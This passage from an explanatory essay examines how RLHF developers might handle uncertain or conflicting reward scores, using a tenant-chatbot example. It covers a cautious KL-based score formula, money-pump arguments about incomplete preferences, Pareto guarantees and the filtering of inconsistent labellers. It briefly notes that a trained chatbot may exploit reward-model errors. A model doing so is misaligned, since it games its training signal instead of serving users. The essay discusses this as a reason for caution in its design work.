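When the chatbot can't ask, the developer may want to give the worse context more weight than an average does. At the extreme, the developer can compare responses by their worst score alone. A and B then score 0.8 each and D scores 1.4, so D ranks first.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a formula that covers the whole range between the average and the worst case. It replaces a response's uncertain score $r$ with

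$$-b\,\log \mathbb{E}\!\left[e^{-r/b}\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the possible scores and $b$ is a positive number that sets the degree of caution. As $b$ grows, the result approaches the ordinary average. As $b$ shrinks towards zero, it approaches the lowest possible score. With $b$ at 1, A gets $-\log\left(\tfrac{1}{2}e^{-2.2}+\tfrac{1}{2}e^{-0.8}\right)$, or 1.27, and so does B. D keeps its 1.4 because its score never varies. Averaging puts A and B above D, and this formula puts D first unless $b$ is above about 2.4.

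The formula comes from an imaginary contest. An adversary may change the probabilities of the possible scores from the developer's estimate $p$ to some other distribution $q$, in order to make the response look bad. The further $q$ is from $p$, the more the adversary pays. The price is $b$ times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The cautious score is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

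$$\min_q\ \left\{\mathbb{E}_q[r] + b\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\right\}$$

The adversary's best distribution, $q^*$, multiplies each probability in $p$ by $e^{-r/b}$ and rescales the results to add up to one. Substituting $q^*$ into the definition of the divergence shows that the total for any $q$ equals $b\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q^*)$ plus the cautious score. This divergence is never negative and is zero only when $q = q^*$, so the total is smallest at $q^*$.

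For response A, the adversary raises the probability of an unhurried tenant from 50% to 80%, which lowers the average score from 1.5 to 1.08. Adding the 0.20 penalty for this change gives a total of 1.27 after rounding. Changing the probabilities does not affect D's score.

### What the cautious formula assumes

Hahami and colleagues designed the formula for a different problem, in which developers train several reward models that disagree about a response. A chatbot that learns to earn high scores may exploit the errors of whichever model scores responses too high, so it makes sense to lower the score when the models disagree. More data could resolve that kind of disagreement, but not the conflict between the hurried and unhurried scores.

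The developer also has to choose $b$. Hahami and colleagues set it equal to β, the weight on the penalty that keeps the trained model near its starting point, but they say the two numbers serve different purposes and needn't match. They also derive a mirror-image formula, $b\log \mathbb{E}[e^{r/b}]$, which raises uncertain scores and would give A 1.73. This formula follows from a Bayesian argument with no adversary, so the mathematics doesn't require caution. They choose the cautious version because they want to stop the chatbot from exploiting errors.

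A common approximation subtracts the variance divided by $2b$ from the average, which is exact if the possible scores are normally distributed. For A, with a variance of 0.49, the approximation gives 1.26 when $b$ is 1, close to the exact figure. When $b$ is 0.2, it gives 0.28 instead of the exact 0.94, which puts it below A's score in either context.

The most serious problem with a cautious rule is that it has to compare score levels across contexts, which pairwise choices don't reveal. The example fixes C, the evasive answer, at 0 in both contexts, which treats it as equally bad for everyone. Suppose instead that all four responses are worth 1.4 more to unhurried tenants, perhaps because they have time to look up what is missing. Every choice within each context would stay the same, but A would now score 2.2 in both contexts, while D would score 1.4 for hurried tenants and 2.8 for unhurried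 ones. The worst-case rule would then put A first instead of D.

Averaging is safer in this respect, because adding the same amount to every response in one context doesn't change the order of the averages. A developer could also compare responses by how far each falls short of the best one in the same context. A falls short by at most 1.4, B by at most 1.4 and D by at most 0.8, so D comes first wherever the zero points are. However, this order can change if someone adds a response that beats the current best in one context.

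Hahami and colleagues report no experiments of their own. According to their review, Coste and colleagues found in 2024 that cautious ways of combining reward models reduced the exploitation of errors. Eisenstein and colleagues reached similar conclusions, but also found that taking the lowest score can do worse than averaging when there are too few reward models or when they make the same mistakes. These experiments support caution about errors in the reward model, but none of them tested caution on responses that people rank differently in different contexts.

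### The money pump

Another objection is that a system with gaps in its ranking can make a series of choices that each seem acceptable and still end up with something worse than it could have had. Philosophers call this a money pump because, in the usual example, an exploiter collects a payment along the way.

Let A− be a slightly worse version of A, with scores of 2.1 and 0.7. The reward model ranks neither A nor A− against B. Suppose a system has A and someone offers to exchange it for B. Since A isn't better than B, accepting seems permissible. Someone then offers to exchange B for A−. Since B isn't better than A−, accepting again seems permissible. The system now has A−, though it could have kept A by declining both offers.

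This could happen to a chatbot over several releases. A developer might replace short answers with thorough ones in one release, then replace those with short answers that contain a few more mistakes than the originals. If the reward model doesn't rank the thorough answers against either set of short ones, neither change counts as making the answers worse, but the final answers are worse than the original ones.

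Gustafsson accepts that this pump is weaker than those against cyclic preferences, because the system's preferences don't force it to accept both exchanges. If it stops at B, the exploiter gains no payment. But Gustafsson argues that someone who accepts both has knowingly paid for what she could have kept, which is irrational. He thinks that if a series of choices is irrational, at least one choice in it must be too, unless the person's preferences or beliefs are at fault. Neither choice looks irrational by itself, so he concludes that the fault lies in the gap in her preferences.

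Thornley answers with a rule that the system must never choose anything worse than an option it has already turned down, which requires it to remember those options. After giving up A for B, the system may keep B but may not take A−. The rule doesn't require the system to act against its ranking, since A− isn't better than B.

Thornley argues that the rule never forces a bad choice if the system's ranking is transitive and it can foresee the offers and its own later choices. Suppose the system turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z. The rule could force a bad choice only by excluding Y when Z is worse than Y. But the rule excludes Y only if Y is worse than X, and by transitivity Z is then worse than X too. Both options are therefore worse than X, so a system with foresight would have taken X. If the system can't foresee the offers, Thornley says, we can blame any loss on its ignorance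 instead of its preferences.

The main disagreement is about whether past options should matter. Gustafsson assumes that what it is rational to choose depends only on what a person can still reach. When she is choosing between B and A−, she can no longer get A, so it shouldn't affect her choice. He also argues against escaping money pumps by resolving to stick to a plan. The memory rule conflicts with his assumption because it treats the same two options differently depending on what came before. But Gustafsson is asking what rationality requires. A developer building a system can keep a record of earlier releases and reject any new one that does worse than one of them in every context, whether or not rationality requires it.

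Some rules are so cautious that the system misses improvements. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell argue that a system that avoids such losses will behave as if it were maximising a single utility. A critic in the discussion of the post objects that they consider only one rule for handling gaps, under which the system refuses any exchange that is worse by even one of its rankings. This rule stops the pump above, because the system refuses to give up A for B. But if accepting B would have led to an offer of A+, which beats A in both contexts, the system never gets A+.

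### Choosing a whole plan

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) avoids both losses by having the system compare whole plans instead of single exchanges. At each step, the system considers the plans that are still open and acceptable, and follows any plan that none of the others beat at an earlier step. In the first pump, the plan that ends with A− loses to the plan of keeping A, so the system never follows it. In the second, the plan that ends with A+ beats the plan of keeping A, so the system accepts B on the way.

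Petersen proves that this rule prevents such losses both when the system knows what will follow from its choices and when chance events intervene. The proofs don't need full transitivity, only that the ranking contain no cycle in which each option is at least as good as the next and one of them is strictly better. This matters because *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity* argues that any plausible theory for choosing with incomplete preferences will break transitivity if it accepts that you shouldn't prefer one option to another that never does worse. The paper also argues that money pumps are a more serious problem for intransitive preferences than for incomplete ones.

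A system that remembers its choices won't necessarily fill in all the gaps in its ranking. Petersen compares such a system to a mule that can't compare hay with water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it was free to choose either at the start. For systems that face unforeseen choices, Petersen also proves a limit on how closely their behaviour can approach that of a system with a complete ranking. In the cases he covers, some sets of options remain unranked no matter how many choices the system makes.

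Memory makes behaviour depend on history. A system that has turned down A must avoid A−, while an identical one that was never offered A may choose it. This is awkward for a chatbot that talks to each tenant separately, because it could give two tenants different answers to the same question. The developer could avoid this by fixing one plan for all conversations.

### Guarantees about undominated policies

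These rules assume that the developer knows the scores in each context. Drago and colleagues ask what still holds when she has to learn several scores for each response from labellers who may answer "incomparable". They study policies, or complete ways of behaving, and call a policy undominated (or Pareto optimal) if no other policy does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. The even mixture of A and B is a policy, and it beats D in both contexts, so always sending D is dominated, even though neither A nor B alone beats D in both.

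Suppose the learned scores reproduce the labeller's answer probabilities exactly. Then the policy with the highest total learned score also has the highest true total. With two objectives, any policy that is best for some pair of positive weights on the learned scores is undominated under the true scores. Drago and colleagues don't guarantee that the developer will find every undominated policy.

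This is because the four-answer model does not determine the size of the conflict. If the developer assumes that the labeller is twice as sensitive to conflict as she is, the learned scores will show half the true conflict. A would get 1.85 and 1.15 instead of 2.2 and 0.8. Giving hurried use all the weight in the learned scores would have the same effect as giving it 75% of the weight in the true scores, so the developer could never find a policy that was best only under a more lopsided weighting of the true scores.

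A cautious developer also can't determine from the labeller's answers which response to send. Halving the conflict raises A's cautious score at $b=1$ from 1.27 to 1.44, above D's 1.4, but both sets of scores fit those answers equally well.

With three objectives, the guarantee covers weightings that are close to equal and becomes approximate for less equal ones. If the developer has the right sensitivity, then even with all the weight on one learned objective, no other policy can be better on all three objectives by more than a quarter of the range of the objective that varies most. Drago and colleagues call the guarantees vacuous for more than three objectives, which is a severe limit for a developer who wants a separate score for each of ten contexts.

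### Removing unstable comparisons from the data

Developers could instead remove the conflicting comparisons before training. An ordinary reward model would still rank the pair, because it gives each response a score. In the tenant example, suppose the labeller makes 75% of her comparisons in a hurry and the developer deletes every comparison between A and B. The labeller still picks A over C 85% of the time and B over C 75% of the time, so the fitted scores are 1.73 for A and 1.10 for B. With β at 1, training would multiply the odds of sending A rather than B by about 1.9.

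Removing labellers can also have large effects. When Ghafouri and colleagues left out the less consistent labellers, 18.6% of harm verdicts changed, but this doesn't show that the new verdicts are better or would train a better reward model.

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend treating an inconsistent label according to its cause. They suggest excluding the label, or giving it less weight, if the labeller had no preference to report. If she formed her preference on the spot, the developer should improve the question and interpret the label with caution. If the question or the screen was at fault, the developer should fix it. If a labeller always picks A when she is in a hurry and B otherwise, her labels need none of these remedies and are informative as long as the developer records the context.

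Developers also could not easily screen out inconsistent labellers in advance. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological, psychological and behavioural traits explained little or none of the differences in consistency. A developer who wants to filter labellers therefore has to pay for repeated comparisons first.

A direct test of filtering would need at least three reward models: one trained on all the comparisons, one on the comparisons that passed a stability test, and one on a random sample of the same size as the filtered set. Without the random sample, researchers couldn't separate the effect of removing unstable labels from the effect of having less data. They should test all three models on new choices in recorded contexts, including pairs that the filter would have removed. Testing only on stable pairs would give the filtered model an unfair advantage.

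Hahami and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Xu and colleagues in which a reward model passes uncertain cases to a stronger AI judge. This may help when the reward model is uncertain which response is better, but the stronger judge still wouldn't have information about whether the tenant is in a hurry. To test asking the user, researchers could randomly assign each tenant to one of three chatbots: one that asks how much time the tenant has, one that always sends D, or one that sends A or B at random. They could record how many tenants in each group gave up before getting an answer and how many missed an exception that applied to them.
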